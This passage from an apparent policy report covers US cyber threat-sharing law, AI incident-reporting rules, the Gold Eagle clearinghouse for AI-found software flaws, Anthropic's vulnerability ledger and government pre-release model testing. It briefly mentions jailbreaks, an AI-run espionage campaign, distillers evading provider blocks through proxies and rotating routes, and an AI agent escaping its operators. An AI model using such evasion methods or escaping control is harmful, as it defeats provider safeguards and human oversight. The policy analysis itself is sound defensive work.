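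A little over six months later, on 3 February, Andersen told reporters at an industry event that the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive adds that agencies were circulating a draft memo on how to set it up and that officials wanted several options to choose from. Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel a need to build a parallel group.

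In a sense industry already had such a centre, since the Frontier Model Forum's members had been exchanging warnings for almost a year. The IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, argues that existing centres should do the work instead. This argument has considerable merit. A bank's security team already reads warnings from the financial sector's ISAC, trusts the people who send them and has agreed rules on confidentiality. An attack that an AI model helped to run still reaches the bank as a stolen password or a malicious file, and the bank responds in much the same way.

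Existing centres are weaker on information about the models themselves. A new jailbreak matters to a hospital that has built a chatbot on the affected model, to a bank and to the developer, but no single sector's centre covers all three. A small specialist team could explain such findings and send them out through the existing ISACs. This would require far less new trust than creating another membership body. In July 2026, the White House (2026) launched a separate arrangement for software flaws, the Gold Eagle initiative.

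Officials and companies also need somewhere to discuss what the data mean. For nearly two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which let operators advise the government in closed meetings. Federal law normally requires advisory committees to meet in public, but CIPAC was exempt. The exemption matters because a utility will not describe an unrepaired weakness in public. The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025, and in February 2026 CISA was still developing a successor, since named ANCHOR-CI. Companies that had suddenly lost one forum had some reason to see how the next one worked before saying much in it.

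### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Worries about privacy, reputation and competition law can make a company's lawyers reluctant to approve a report. Lawmakers passed the 2015 sharing law after companies and others said they needed a framework of protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

The law covers two kinds of material. "Cyber threat indicators" include technical traces, methods of defeating a security control and descriptions of vulnerabilities, so the term is broader than the indicators of compromise discussed so far. "Defensive measures" are the tools and techniques that detect or block a threat. If a company shares either for a cybersecurity purpose and follows the law's conditions, it gets several protections:

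- **Liability.** Nobody can sue it for the act of sharing. When the recipient is the federal government, the company generally has to use the channel that CISA runs to get this protection. A private email to a contact at another agency may not qualify.
- **Competition law.** Two rivals may exchange threat data without breaching antitrust law. They may not use the occasion to fix prices or divide up customers.
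- **Freedom of information.** The government must withhold the material from people who request it under disclosure laws.
- **Regulation and privilege.** Regulators may not use the material to punish the company for lawful activities, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the law also authorises companies to monitor their own networks and run defensive measures on them. In return, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat before sharing data about it. This can be complicated for an AI developer. When a hacktivist used stolen API keys, the attacker's requests were in the same records as those of the keys' real owners. The developer could send the attacker's requests to CISA, but would have to remove the personal details from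 the owners' requests.

Congress wrote these definitions years before chatbots writing exploits became a concern. The address of a server from which an attacker controls stolen accounts plainly counts as an indicator. A jailbreak probably does too, if a model's safeguards count as a security control. A developer's finding that its next model can break into corporate networks fits the definitions less easily, because it describes an ability and not yet a threat to anyone's system. This gap may explain why the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers dangerous capabilities as well as attacks, still wants the government to clarify what antitrust law allows.

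The liability protection also covers only the sharing of threat data, which is less than companies sometimes assume. If a hospital tells CISA about an intrusion, patients can still sue it for leaving their records exposed.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress has since extended it only for short periods.

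| Date | What Congress did | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let the law lapse | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Restored it in the bill that reopened the government | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | Renewed it, with effect back to the 2025 lapse | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Extended it in a stopgap measure | 11 December 2026 |

The law was extended past 30 September 2026, but only by ten weeks. Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, reported the House's approval of the extension on 8 September. In early November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, confirmed that the protections were in place until 11 December. On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend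 the law again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, wrote that day that the law would expire on Friday, 11 December, unless Congress acted.

Matishak also counts "a handful" of lapses in two years, but the dates of the extensions show two, one of six weeks in autumn 2025 and one of a few days at the start of February 2026. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* records the end of the first. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, so it covered companies that had kept sharing in the meantime. Companies deciding whether to send a report in October 2025 could not have counted on that protection.

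Sharing remained legal during the lapses. Mayer Brown advised that companies could still exchange data with the government, but without the law's protections, and that anything they had shared earlier stayed protected. Denis Calderone, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Alger that some organisations paused their programmes entirely until the protections returned. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that those that had stopped might not start again for an extension of about two months. Both accounts are plausible, and the lapse probably reduced sharing somewhat and took up a lot of lawyers' time. But neither account includes a count of reports before and after, and many of the people warning of damage sell security services.

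The repeated deadlines may do more harm than the gaps. To join an automated exchange, a company has to write contracts, connect systems and train staff, which takes months. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock, another security firm, argued in Alger's article that the uncertainty changes companies' calculations before any law expires.

Almost everybody involved says they want a longer renewal, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one. In autumn 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year extension with some changes, and two senators, one from each party, proposed a ten-year extension without changes. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the renewal then stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Donald McFarlane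 of Xcape, a practitioner quoted in Alger's article, shared Paul's concern about government overreach but thought that weakening the liability shield or opening threat data to freedom-of-information requests would solve the wrong problem.

In November 2026 business groups tried to get round the obstacle by attaching a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The coalition, which is backed by industries including banking and utilities, has 35 groups, according to DiMolfetta's *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026). Paul's chairmanship ends when the Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire is likely to succeed him. That removes one obstacle, but a single determined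 senator can still slow a bill down.

### Duties to report

Doc McConnell, of the security firm Finite State, told Alger that the United States had bet on voluntary sharing, while the European Union and others had chosen mandatory reports. The contrast holds for threat data, but American states have begun to impose reporting duties on AI developers, and a federal reporting duty for infrastructure operators has been pending since 2022.

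| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A comparable safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
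| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days by type of harm | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US critical infrastructure rule | Operators in sectors such as energy, water and health | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Delayed past its legal deadline of October 2025 |

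These rules might not have required Anthropic to report the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. California's definition depends on deaths, injuries, or a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Nothing Anthropic disclosed about the campaign comes close to that, and New York's law takes a similar approach. The European duty would probably have applied only if an intrusion had led to one of the listed harms. The American infrastructure rule would require a breached chemical manufacturer or bank to report, not the developer whose records showed how the attack worked.

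On this reading, none of the four would clearly have required Anthropic to report the best-documented AI-run attack of that year. They mostly produce accident reports, which reach officials after serious harm, while threat intelligence is most useful before it. Lowering the reporting thresholds would bring in more threat intelligence, but every developer would then have to decide which of thousands of banned accounts to report, and the receiving office would need analysts to read the reports. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with cyber threats.

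The infrastructure rule would come closest to giving government a regular supply of attack data. CISA estimated in its 2024 draft that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. In February 2026 Andersen hoped to announce something "in the next couple of weeks". Even under a finished rule, CISA would learn only what victims can see, and victims often cannot tell that an attacker used an AI model. To find that out, CISA would have to match a victim's report with a developer's voluntary one.

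### What government sends back

Companies complain that they hear nothing back after reporting to government. The advisory on distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026 is a good example of government sharing information in return. The agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

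The advisory's description of the methods is more useful to developers than its accusation. The Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also sent requests through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", which hide a user's location. When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also spread the work over several American providers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. Detecting it requires someone who can see activity across all the providers. The agencies labelled the advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may read it, including the companies it names.

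Public advisories are slow and leave out secret sources. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for classified and unclassified channels between AI developers and the intelligence agencies, along with faster security clearances for industry staff. The AI Action Plan adopted part of this proposal by calling on federal agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know of with the private sector. A developer that learned which foreign group was trying to steal its models could search its own records for signs of that group's usual methods. The government would have to trust the developer to keep the information secret, and smaller developers without cleared staff would get little from classified channels.

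The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber and signals-intelligence agency, runs a threat-sharing service in which partners both contribute and receive data. Under a "limited use" rule that parliament passed in 2024, the agency may use what a victim tells it to help that victim and warn others, but may not give it to a regulator for enforcement against the victim. A regulator can still demand the same facts from the victim directly. The American law offers more protection because it also blocks lawsuits over the sharing, but the Australian law has no expiry date.

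On 8 December 2026 the NSA said it was collaborating with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services targeting "their models, research, and people". The statement, which Lotz (2026) quotes at length in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, does not identify the companies or specify what information the NSA gives them, through what channel or since when. The agency may be sending developers valuable warnings, but the statement is not evidence that it is.

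The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the NSA's statement as an apparent response to news that the agency was considering sweeping limits on cryptography research with AI, and that AI companies had paused such work under pressure from the agency. The rules under consideration would reportedly require security clearances for sensitive work and let the NSA see any significant code-breaking result first. The agency denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

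A compulsory first look would send information from the companies to the NSA, the opposite of what developers had asked for. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a company that handed over a new way to break encryption could not be sure which purpose the agency would use it for first.

### Exchange across borders

Attackers rent servers in one country to hit victims in another, and the developer whose model they use may be in a third. The Five Eyes agencies have long-standing channels for such cases. Most other countries depend on looser promises. The newest is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026 by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines (The Next Web, *AI firms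 sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026).

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert from Anthropic to the French government would therefore fall under the Call, while one to CISA would still depend on American law and Anthropic's own judgement. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, two signatories could also disagree about whether to report the same attack.

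After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). In the same month, the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused Chinese companies of raiding American models. Neither government is likely to share indicators that reveal how it tracks the other's hackers. The line could be more useful if an AI agent escaped its operators and started attacking systems in both countries, because each government would want to know quickly that the other had not ordered the attack.

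## How software flaws found by AI are pooled and fixed

Organizations cannot share details of an unfixed software flaw as freely as the address of an attacker's server, because anyone who learns of the flaw may be able to exploit it. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, developed around human researchers, who found flaws fairly slowly. In 2026 AI models were finding thousands of flaws, and the US government and several software companies set up clearinghouses to sort them.

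### The steps and deadlines of coordinated disclosure

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* divides the work into five steps. The slides *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) add some detail on what the analysts do. They come from the Open Charge Alliance, an industry group for electric-vehicle charging.

1. **Collection.** CISA receives reports from finders and makers, and looks for flaws in public sources. Analysts search existing records and old cases to make sure the flaw is new, then open a case.
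2. **Analysis.** An analyst puts the finder in touch with the maker and asks the maker to confirm the claim. A laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.
3. **Mitigation.** The maker develops a patch or another way to reduce the risk.
4. **Application.** Users get time to protect themselves before the public hears about the flaw.
5. **Disclosure.** CISA publishes an advisory and a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.

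The timing of publication depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, how much harm it could do and how long the maker needs to fix it. If a maker does not respond, or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact them, even if no fix exists. Private researchers often allow 90 days, a limit popularised by Google's Project Zero team. Publishing an unfixed flaw puts users at risk, but without the threat of publication a maker could leave the flaw in place for years while attackers found it.

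On 15 July 2026 CISA, the NSA and the British, Dutch and Japanese cyber response bodies issued joint guidance for software manufacturers and online services that want to set up a disclosure programme. According to Inside Privacy, it encourages them to be open about how they receive, evaluate and fix reported flaws. The guidance is most useful to companies with staff to assign to this work. But much of the world's software depends on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, and many of its maintainers are volunteers.

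### Why AI strains the routine

Maintainers used to complain that AI-written bug reports were mostly nonsense. Language models have since gone from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Better reports mean more work for maintainers, who can close a nonsensical report quickly but have to write, test and release a fix for a correct one.

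The finders are short of people too. In October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of scanning and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Unlike volunteers with day jobs, large software makers can move engineers onto the problem. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

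Disclosure deadlines also work badly when reports arrive in bulk. Suppose a maintainer receives 50 valid reports in one week and each fix takes two working days. The fixes would take 100 working days, but a 90-day deadline allows only about 64. The finder must either publish unfixed flaws or extend the deadline, and a maintainer who expects an extension has less reason to hurry.

Several people may also use similar models to search the same popular program and report the same flaw. Releasing a fix for open-source software shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to produce an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery, which leaves users very little time to install the patch.

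### What the order told the Treasury to build

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that participants do not all search the same code. It is also to find and validate flaws, and to set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches.

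The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days late. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The order also requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director and the national cyber director. The order itself provides no money, and the White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle would use existing government authorities and resources.

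Much of the infrastructure for this work belongs to Carnegie Mellon University. Its Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the Pentagon, includes the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Since 2020 CERT/CC has used the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where people who find a flaw can discuss it privately with the software's makers and analysts. CISA's disclosure programme already ran on VINCE before Gold Eagle existed.

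Accounts differ on which system a report enters first. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the place where anyone could report a flaw to Gold Eagle. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August puts Gold Eagle first, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*: Gold Eagle screens AI-generated reports in bulk and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, also describes two platforms in that order. CISA's version is probably more reliable because it is later and CISA helps run the system.

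### An invented report on its way through

In this hypothetical example, a regional bank's security team runs an AI model over an open-source library that reads scanned forms, and the model reports a flaw. Its steps follow the public descriptions of Gold Eagle and, where officials have said little, the usual practice of CISA and CERT/CC.

The bank submits its report to Gold Eagle. Another company has scanned the same library and found the same flaw, but its report describes a different symptom. Gold Eagle's software should match the two reports so that the maintainer receives one message. If the software misses the match, the maintainer wastes time on a duplicate, and if it wrongly combines reports of two different flaws, the maintainer could overlook one of them.

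Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw exists, for instance by reproducing it on an isolated copy of the library. A White House official described a team of industry and government engineers who triage, prioritise and fix confirmed flaws, but did not say how many there were or who employed them.

CERT/CC and CISA rank flaws with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It leads to a decision about urgency instead of a numerical score, based on factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and what harm they could do. Nobody is attacking the invented library yet, but both hospitals and banks use it, so an analyst might rank its flaw fairly high. Gold Eagle may use the same method, but K&L Gates noted that by late July the administration had not explained how it would set priorities.

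The report now becomes a case in VINCE, where an analyst introduces the bank's team to the maintainer, who confirms the flaw and writes a fix, perhaps with the engineers' help. If the maintainer never answered, CISA could publish the flaw after 45 days, but it would have to weigh publication against the danger to every hospital still running the library.

Getting the fix to users may be the hardest part, because companies often don't document the open-source code in their commercial products. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes how CISA and private companies spent months finding and repairing software affected by the 2021 flaw in the logging tool Log4j. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to pass on details of flaws without leaks. In the invented case, Gold Eagle has to reach the companies that built the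 library into their products, and then the hospitals and banks that bought those products. CISA finally publishes the advisory and the CVE record, but each hospital must still find a time to install the patch, and Gold Eagle cannot force it to.

### Who will send reports

Gold Eagle can coordinate only those who choose to join. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they wanted and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought a more realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

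CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. In that role, it could be useful even if it covered only a small share of all flaws, as long as those flaws affected many industries at once. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to turn to Gold Eagle when they know that a flaw "needs national coordination". GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, sees the main benefit in sending information to local governments and other small operators that cannot find flaws themselves.

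Legal risk may keep some companies from taking part. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 sharing law offers some protection, but K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), suggests that contracts with participants could provide protections where the law is uncertain. The government could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing standard terms.

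Independent researchers have less protection than companies. Under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors are not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy does not stop private parties from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges, and any administration can withdraw it.

### Analysts, the Treasury and a central store

Any reports that arrive still need people to deal with them. Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the programme "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". He pointed out that CISA's list of known exploited flaws already had more than 1,600 entries and that federal agencies were missing its mandatory deadlines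 for fixing them.

Paul Ruggiero, a spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute, said that AI would help analyse and prioritise reports before they reached CERT/CC. Gunter Ollmann, the technology chief of the security firm Cobalt, added that duplicate scanning wastes time that analysts could spend on fixes. Both points are sound, but most of the savings come early in the process. Merging three reports into one saves the maintainer some reading, but she still has to write the same fix. Lorenc also thinks that validation matters less than it did, because companies have become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

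Gold Eagle could help more by telling maintainers and operators what to fix first. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, and maintainers usually do not. If a hospital or factory cannot patch a specialised system, analysts could also suggest another way to protect it. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August.

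The Treasury is an odd agency to lead this work. Moussouris said it has neither the mission nor the relationships, whereas researchers and software makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA, which Congress had given the role. The Treasury does oversee an industry with early experience of AI-found flaws, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos. CISA also helps run the clearinghouse, so researchers may seldom deal with the Treasury. The choice of leader would matter more if banks and hospitals competed for the same few analysts.

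A database of unfixed flaws is also likely to attract thieves. Moussouris called it "a juicy target for adversaries", who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand separate projects and companies. K&L Gates sees an advantage in the Software Engineering Institute's legal status, which generally bars it from competing with private industry and requires it to avoid conflicts of interest. That should reassure a company worried about its rivals, but it does not keep out foreign hackers. VINCE has held sensitive reports since 2020, so the danger is not new, but it grows as the system holds more unfixed flaws.

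Some finders may also worry that the government will use the flaws they report for spying. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. CISA exempts reports made through its disclosure programme from this process. A flaw that becomes a VINCE case in that programme should therefore be exempt, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers a flaw that Gold Eagle receives and never passes on. Since the NSA's director has a formal role in the clearinghouse, a written commitment to exempt every submission would be useful.

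### The private hubs

By the time Gold Eagle opened, industry was building its own clearinghouses. The Linux Foundation created Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, to help open-source projects find and handle flaws. Chainguard launched Athena, which also focuses on open-source software, with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat set up a third, Lightwell.

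Stamos concluded there was "no need for the government to step in". Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, likewise asked why the government had not put more resources into existing structures. The private hubs work directly with the people who write the code. But they cannot draw on classified intelligence about attackers, and a small water utility is unlikely to belong to any of them.

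The practical problem for someone who finds a flaw is whom to tell. Reporting it to Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle at once could create the duplicates that all three are supposed to prevent, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. Lorenc said the organisers of the industry efforts hope to work with Gold Eagle and with one another, and imagined a flowchart showing whom to tell in what order. Anthropic has said it will take part in Gold Eagle as well as supporting Akrites. If the hubs agreed on a common format for reports, finders could submit a flaw once and the hubs could forward it when necessary.

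### Results since August

As of early December 2026, neither the Treasury nor CISA appears to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many duplicates it has removed or how many fixes it has helped to deliver. Chris Butera, a CISA cyber official, discussed how the programme was coordinating the discovery of bugs in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026) in October. In August, Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The longer the government waits, the harder it will be to separate Gold Eagle's effect from the effects of the private hubs and of better models.

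DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported on 23 October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving for a new role in November.

### What Anthropic's ledger shows

Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models have found in open-source software in a public ledger. This work grew out of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. The table combines figures for 2 November from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Patrick Garrity's critical review for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

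| Status on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those reviewers confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries marked as disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Entries marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Entries withdrawn | 419 |
| Entries marked as fixed | 217 |

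Garrity's review counted 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. If the 5,087 disclosed entries include the fixed flaws, they exceed the review's total of 5,083 by only four.

The 4% figure understates how well maintainers are coping, because many of the reports were new. When VulnCheck examined the ledger in September, it listed 202 flaws as fixed and another 2,096 as reported. More than half of the reports outstanding in November were about two months old at most, and still within a 90-day limit. Comparing November's 217 fixes only with the flaws already reported or fixed in September gives a rate of about 9%. An even fairer measure would be the share of all reports sent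 in a single month that had a fix 90 days later.

The lack of progress on older reports is harder to excuse. Maintainers had about 2,100 reports waiting in September. Over the next two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes. This fits with maintainers being overwhelmed, but it could also mean that Anthropic is slow to update the ledger or does not hear about some repairs.

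There is some evidence that the ledger misses repairs. VulnCheck found 442 published CVE records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of flaws the ledger marks as fixed, and software makers usually publish a record when they have a fix. Some of the 442 may concern commercial products, which the ledger leaves out. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German reply to the review, adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch flaws in their own software, and that the ledger includes none of this work. The ratio therefore cannot measure Project Glasswing as a whole. It also gives a trivial bug the same weight as a dangerous one.

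Garrity also questions the quality of the findings. Outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but he asks how that rate accounts for duplicates and withdrawn entries. A duplicate report can describe a real flaw, but it gives the maintainer no new information. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. One project cannot represent all open-source software, but its maintainers know better than an outside reviewer whether odd behaviour in their program is a security problem.

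In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for projects that ask to join. Because maintainers opt in, they know to expect reports and may be better prepared to handle them. Garrity objects that the service leaves maintainers to validate the reports. That would relieve Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by giving more work to people who have even less time.

### How many flaws there were in 2026

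The 442 records that credit Anthropic make up roughly 0.5% of the CVE records published in 2026 up to 9 November, according to VulnCheck. That implies a total of about 88,000, or between about 80,000 and 98,000 allowing for rounding. AI could still have played a large role in finding the other flaws, since a company that uses a model to search its own code need not credit the model's developer.

VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting two of the 442 flaws, or about 0.5%. Its review of the first half of the year had found that attackers exploited 1.3% of the flaws it could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. At that rate, they would have exploited about six of the 442. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

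Sorting so many flaws depends on accurate records, and CISA published a plan to improve the CVE catalogue in September. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) found experts sceptical, partly because the agency had not released baseline measurements or dealt with the identifiers that show which software a flaw affects. A hospital that cannot match a record to the products it runs has to work out whether it needs the patch. NIST asked in August for ideas on modernising its National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the system around the CVE catalogue.

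## How governments obtain unreleased models to test

AI models can find thousands of software flaws within months of their release, so governments want to test each new model before it is released. Officials cannot buy or download an unreleased model, because it runs only on computers that the developer owns or rents. The American and British governments get access through agreements that developers can refuse. European Union law lets officials demand access and fine a company that withholds it.

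### CAISI's agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding. Such memorandums record what both sides intend, but courts usually cannot enforce them.

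On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with which it has testing agreements. The main public account of the terms is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate a model before release, continue testing it afterwards and do related research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements.

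Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, so tests of the ordinary version alone may measure its refusals instead of its hacking ability. Tests without the full safeguards show what an attacker could do after stealing the model or finding a reliable jailbreak. They also overstate what a typical customer could do, so testers need to report which version they used.

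CAISI's staff cannot judge every answer. For example, it takes someone who knows how nuclear weapons work to tell whether a model has given useful advice on one. CAISI therefore convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

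Some of the testing can take place in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about foreign hackers or weapons. The public terms don't specify where the rest happens. CAISI could send its questions to a model on the developer's servers, which would keep the model under the developer's control but let the developer see the questions. It could instead run a copy on government computers, which would hide the questions but give the government the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model.

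In March, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If the methods work, neither CAISI nor a model's developer would have to trust the other with its most sensitive material.

NIST describes any resulting improvements to products as voluntary. Under these agreements alone, a developer could release a model despite an alarming test result, but Executive Order 14409 has since added a separate review for the models most capable of hacking.

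### What the public terms leave out

NIST's announcement does not specify how long CAISI may keep a model. Keeping old versions lets testers run new tests on them and measure progress properly. But a version without safeguards is more dangerous than the one on sale, and a government archive of such versions would attract the same thieves as a store of unfixed software flaws.

NIST has not published the security standard that CAISI must meet, or said who would bear the cost if somebody stole a model from a government computer. CAISI's agreements with developers may well cover both points, but outsiders cannot check, and a smaller developer deciding whether to sign cannot compare its terms with Google's or OpenAI's.

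The most delicate omission is probably how the results may be used. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can break into a type of controller common in power stations. CISA would want to warn the operators, the NSA might prefer to keep the method for its own spying, and the Pentagon might consider the result when choosing a supplier. NIST lists information-sharing and a better understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims, which are broad enough to allow all of these uses. The 2015 sharing law may not cover such a finding, so the developer must rely on whatever its own agreement provides.

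The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

### AISI's access and its interruption

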